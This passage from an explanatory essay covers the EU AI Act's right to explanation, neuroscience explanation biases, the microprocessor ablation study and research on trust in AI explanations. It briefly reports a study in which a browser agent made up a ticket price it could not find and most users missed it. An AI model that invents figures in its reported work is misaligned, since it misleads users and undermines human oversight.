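They argue that Article 86 must reach a little further than the GDPR, or it would add nothing. On their reading, it covers in principle any use of an AI system's output that could substantially influence the result. If the lender's staff weighed the thin-file score against other evidence, the applicant might have a right to an explanation under Article 86 but not under the GDPR. But Recital 171 is narrower and refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output.

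Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European federation of consumer organisations, takes this to mean that the GDPR has priority where both could apply. BEUC also argues that the Court's reasoning in CK's case should govern Article 86, because both laws require "meaningful" explanations and aim to help people use their other rights. The argument is persuasive, but BEUC campaigns for strong consumer rights, and the two laws describe the content of the explanation in different words.

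### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 12 and 13. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by product-safety laws, such as those for medical devices.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The *Article 86* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online guide to the act, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. So the right to an explanation is formally already in force, more than a year before the lender's software must keep logs or its provider must help the lender interpret the output.

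It is doubtful that anyone can use the right to an explanation yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. One could argue that the right already applies, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted in August that the Commission's guidance on classification was still a draft.

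The amended Article 111 creates a bigger obstacle. It exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start on 2 December 2027, unless the design changes significantly after that. Read literally, this covers every credit-scoring system in use today. "Operators" includes deployers such as the lender, so the lender might owe no explanation under Article 86 until it significantly changes its software. The Omnibus's preamble describes this grace period mainly as relief for providers, so a court might be reluctant to let a lender rely on it. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their systems change.

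For now, the applicant's safest route is the GDPR. The Commission has also proposed changing the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that those changes were still under negotiation after the AI Omnibus took effect.

### Trade secrets

Companies have legitimate reasons to resist some disclosures. Competitors could copy a scoring model that a lender spent years developing, and applicants who know the exact rules may be able to game them. Dun & Bradstreet Austria argued that trade secrecy meant it owed CK nothing beyond what it had already told her.

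The Court of Justice accepted that trade secrets can limit what a person receives, but held that the company cannot decide this alone. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores the expert wanted CK to have. The Court also held that EU law overrides an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

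Trade secrecy is a weak objection to the explanation in the lender example. Telling one applicant that a stable address would have changed the result reveals much less than disclosing the formula would. Trade secrecy is a stronger objection when someone wants to verify the explanation, because that may require access to the model or to other applicants' results.

### Doubts about individual explanations

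According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the new right to an explanation in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only certain high-risk systems and the GDPR overshadows it. BEUC supports the right but warns that without guidelines it could become a "purely formal obligation". BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons within a fixed time if they refuse.

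CK's experience supports the sceptics, because few people would persist as long as she did. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had failed to give her meaningful information. More than five years later, she was still trying to enforce that ruling, over a contract worth €10 a month.

A good explanation of one decision can also fail to reveal discrimination. BEUC wants explanations to help people recognise it, but the applicant who learns that her three addresses counted against her can't tell whether the model refuses young people or recent immigrants unusually often. The lender's logs could help a regulator find out by comparing many applicants, if the logs included each applicant's data and result and the regulator could obtain information about age or origin. It could then check, for example, whether the thin-file model refuses immigrants more often than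 other applicants with similar finances.

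## Brain regions and microprocessors: locating a function without explaining it

"The thin-file model handled your application" sounds like a reason, even though it leaves out what lowered the applicant's score. Psychologists have studied a similar effect in explanations that mention a part of the brain. Two neuroscientists have used a computer chip to test how much we learn by finding the part that a behaviour depends on.

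### An irrelevant sentence about the brain

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 to 3. In one finding, the "curse of knowledge", people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding.

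Some versions added that, according to brain scans, the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". Like a log entry that names a module, this addition gives a location and a function associated with it. It doesn't show how that function leads to the mistake, so it shouldn't make either explanation better.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original results from 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the brain information raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad ones. It did not raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it.

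### Which parts of the effect have held up

Väth and colleagues tried the curse-of-knowledge example on 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022, with ratings on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding the brain sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the bad one's, from −0.04 to 0.07. This doesn't match the 2008 result, but the study used only one example, and ratings varied a lot from year to year.

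They then ran an online study with 430 people, using all 18 of the original findings. This time, the brain information raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Experts rated bad explanations lower when those explanations included it. But experts were no better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some experienced researchers gave mere restatements 2 or 3 points.

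Naming a brain region seems to affect how well people think they understand something more than it affects their decisions. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and 13,800 participants, found a mild but highly significant effect, which was stronger on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convincing they found an argument or how they voted as mock jurors.

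Pictures of brains have been less persuasive. An experiment in 2008 suggested that they make scientific claims more credible, but *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reported ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. Combining these with the original data gave a tiny estimated effect that could well be zero. Technical vocabulary doesn't seem to add persuasiveness either, since "fMRI imaging" worked no better than "brain scans" in an experiment cited in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor.

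Hopkins and colleagues suspected that people like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more basic processes. They tested this with 259 people and 24 findings from six sciences. For example, male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is near. The good explanation was that they are defending their territory, and the irrelevant addition was that aggression is associated with testosterone. Across all six sciences, such additions raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26. Among online workers, the additions raised ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 but hardly changed ratings of good ones.

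The evidence for a general preference is weaker than these averages suggest. When each field was considered separately, only psychology showed a clearly significant effect. Physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience showed marginal effects, and in social science the additions lowered ratings. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, concluded from four experiments with 385 students that the bias is specific to neuroscience. They suggest it comes from a common belief that the brain is the best explanation of the mind.

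If Hopkins and colleagues are right, people should find a log entry like "expert 37 processed this word" appealing because an expert is a smaller part of the model. If the effect instead depends on beliefs about brains, it may not extend to software at all. But another bias could still apply. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing they are explaining, and a module's name can easily be such a label.

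People's existing beliefs also affect how critically they read. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) found that people judged a brain study to be sound when its result fitted their beliefs and criticised the same study when it didn't. An engineer who already suspects the "avoid obstacle" module may be similarly quick to accept a log that names it.

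### Removing a chip's transistors one at a time

A reader who resists these biases still has to work out what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether common neuroscience methods can do this. They applied them to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles that engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they removed its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

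Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some were essential only to Donkey Kong, so a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that these transistors specialise in that game. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use.

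To see how the mistake could arise, suppose a transistor helps the chip's adder carry a one from the lowest binary digit to the next. Without it, the chip gets 1 + 1 wrong but still gets 1 + 2 right, because only the first sum needs that carry. If Donkey Kong adds two odd numbers as it starts and the other games don't, only Donkey Kong will fail. But the missing transistor would also affect any other program that adds two odd numbers, including Pitfall if it did so later in the game.

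The experiment correctly found that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but calling it the "Donkey Kong transistor" wrongly leads people to expect that no other game will need it. Likewise, if ablating an expert in a language model shows that it is essential to one question, that expert may perform a step that many other questions also require. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the chip only repeated one operation, such as a sum.

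Recording more data didn't solve the problem. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which is about as complete as a log can be. A few transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, but note that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness.

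Some of the other analyses found real features of the chip, such as its clock signal. One correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip was running the game Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could tell which results were right only because they already knew how the chip worked.

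### How neuroscientists replied

The work divided neuroscientists, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Some people at a workshop where Jonas presented it said they had thought of the same idea years before, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador largely agreed with the work's criticism, saying researchers can attribute functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary, change as they learn, and have backup circuits that can take over when others fail.

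Some of these differences make the brain harder to study by removing parts. The chip has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, so the effects of damage should be relatively simple to interpret. In the brain, backup circuits can hide what a removed part did. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, examined this kind of problem in a small network that played an arcade game. They removed every node and connection, singly and in combination, because many functions depend on several parts acting together.

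Sejnowski's strongest objection is that a chip's hardware is separate from its software, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". Nobody designed the 6502 chip for Donkey Kong, so it would be absurd for one of its transistors to specialise in the game. But evolution and learning can shape a brain region for a particular task, as training can shape part of a neural network. The chip experiment shows that finding a part essential to one task and not to two others is weak evidence of specialisation, but it therefore doesn't show that specialised parts are rare in brains or neural networks.

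As an alternative to removing components, Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests setting a transistor's inputs and measuring its output, then doing the same for small groups of transistors and for larger circuits such as adders. Combined with the wiring diagram, these measurements could eventually give engineers the kind of description they want.

Benster compares this approach with a study of larval zebrafish, in which researchers destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity was related to swimming. The results varied widely, and destroying one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. The researchers also stimulated small groups of neurons to see which others they affected. Benster concedes that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules as neatly as a chip does. AI engineers often know where the modules begin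 and end, and can test one directly. For example, they can look up the FourRooms option's preferred move in every cell.

### From a location to a mechanism

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe two strategies for explaining a complex system. Decomposition divides what the system does into simpler operations, and localisation assigns those operations to parts. At its crudest, localisation assigns the whole activity to one part, which raises the question of how that part does it.

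One of their examples is fermentation. In 1897, the chemist Eduard Buchner discovered that juice from crushed yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells, and attributed this to a single enzyme, "zymase". This was progress because it gave chemists something to analyse, but they later found that fermentation takes a series of reactions involving many enzymes. They explained it by working out what each reaction does and how its product is used in the next.

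Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition and localisation as useful assumptions that can fail. If the parts of a system constantly influence one another, it may be impossible to describe what one part does on its own. Researchers can also divide a task into sensible steps but assign a step to the wrong part, as happened with the neural module networks whose `find` modules also did the filtering.

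The philosopher Carl Craver argues in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that explaining a mechanism means describing its parts, their activities and their organisation. He warns that "filler terms" such as "process" and "encode" can hide that nobody knows what a part does. The word "handled" in the lender's reply is an example.

Craver also proposes a test of whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole system does, and making the system perform the task should change what the part does. Ablation provides evidence for the first condition, and a module log can help with the second by showing that a module becomes active during the task. A part that meets both conditions may still have an unknown function.

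*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* illustrates this with an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. Those that can't display video properly all have damage to the video card, so she concludes that the card is necessary for video. "Video card" is an accurate name, unlike "Donkey Kong transistor". Her discovery would be enough for a technician replacing the card, but not for an engineer designing a better one.

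*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which responds partly to Jonas and Kording, proposes a more demanding standard. On this definition, a description of a system is faithful if people can use it to predict the smallest interventions that would produce some other desired behaviour. An engineer with a list of the transistors that Donkey Kong needs could break the game but not make the chip do something else, whereas a description of the adder could help them turn it into a subtractor. It seems reasonable to say that a description like this begins to explain the part, though many users of a log need much less.

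### What explanations do to people's trust in AI

Experiments with AI systems have produced mixed results, as the brain research did. Some use "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but have no useful content, such as "the system recommended this meal because its algorithm selected it". In one study summarised by *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), placebic explanations had as much effect as real ones on trust in a system that recommended healthy choices. Another study found that they could cause misplaced trust.

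But two of the studies it summarises found that placebic explanations worked only when people thought they were dealing with a human. In one, they increased trust when they seemed to come from a person but not when they seemed to come from a machine. In the other, they made human moderators, but not AI moderators, seem less biased. Performance tests can also reveal a difference that satisfaction ratings miss. In research on chess puzzles by the same group as *Beyond Satisfaction*, people did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones.

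Real explanations often increase trust, which is good only if the system deserves it. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that people trusted an optimisation system more when it came with an explanation, whether as rules, pictures or ordinary language. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people saw pairs of AI-generated answers, one objectively better than the other, and didn't always trust the better one more.

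There is evidence on the other side too. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations reduced people's stated trust in a classifier with 97% accuracy but made no difference to their trust in one with 3% accuracy, since people can tell without an explanation that such a system is nearly always wrong. Among the systems with 76% accuracy, people trusted the one with nonsensical explanations least, so they were evidently paying some attention to the explanations' content.

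The most relevant recent evidence concerns agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had made up an estimate for a child's ticket because it couldn't find the price. Only three of those six users noticed, even though they had access to a detailed record of the agent's actions.

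The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work. People caught wrong answers only 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's main actions, the summary closest to a module log, compared with 52% for a written answer with links to evidence and 65% for a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. The study used different tasks for each summary, so some of the gap may come from the tasks.

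The third study tested a new display based on the requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were about 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the original display. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 participants, but a clearer record that makes people more confident in their mistakes is a serious problem for anyone who relies on human oversight.

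None of these experiments isolates the effect of seeing the active module. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether users who saw which module was active understood or predicted the system better than users who did not. The R5 robot experiments of 2017 are still the closest match.

*InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) comes fairly close with a mixture-of-experts system that predicts whether students will pass an online course. People choose a topic for each expert, such as effort or regularity, and each expert receives only the data on its own topic. The 56 teachers surveyed preferred explanations from this kind of system to those from other interpretable designs, and rated them more useful and trustworthy. But the survey didn't test whether teachers could predict what the system would do.

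The researchers say its explanations show that it made a prediction "because and only because" of certain categories. This claim is too strong, since the data can also affect the prediction by influencing the selector, as in the braking example.

*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (2018), an older experiment, showed people the intermediate outputs of a neural module network and of a rival network without modules. People rated the modular network as clearer. They also tried to predict its failures without seeing its final answers. Their predictions were less accurate when the network had learned from experts' examples of how to arrange the modules, although those arrangements presumably made the most sense to people.
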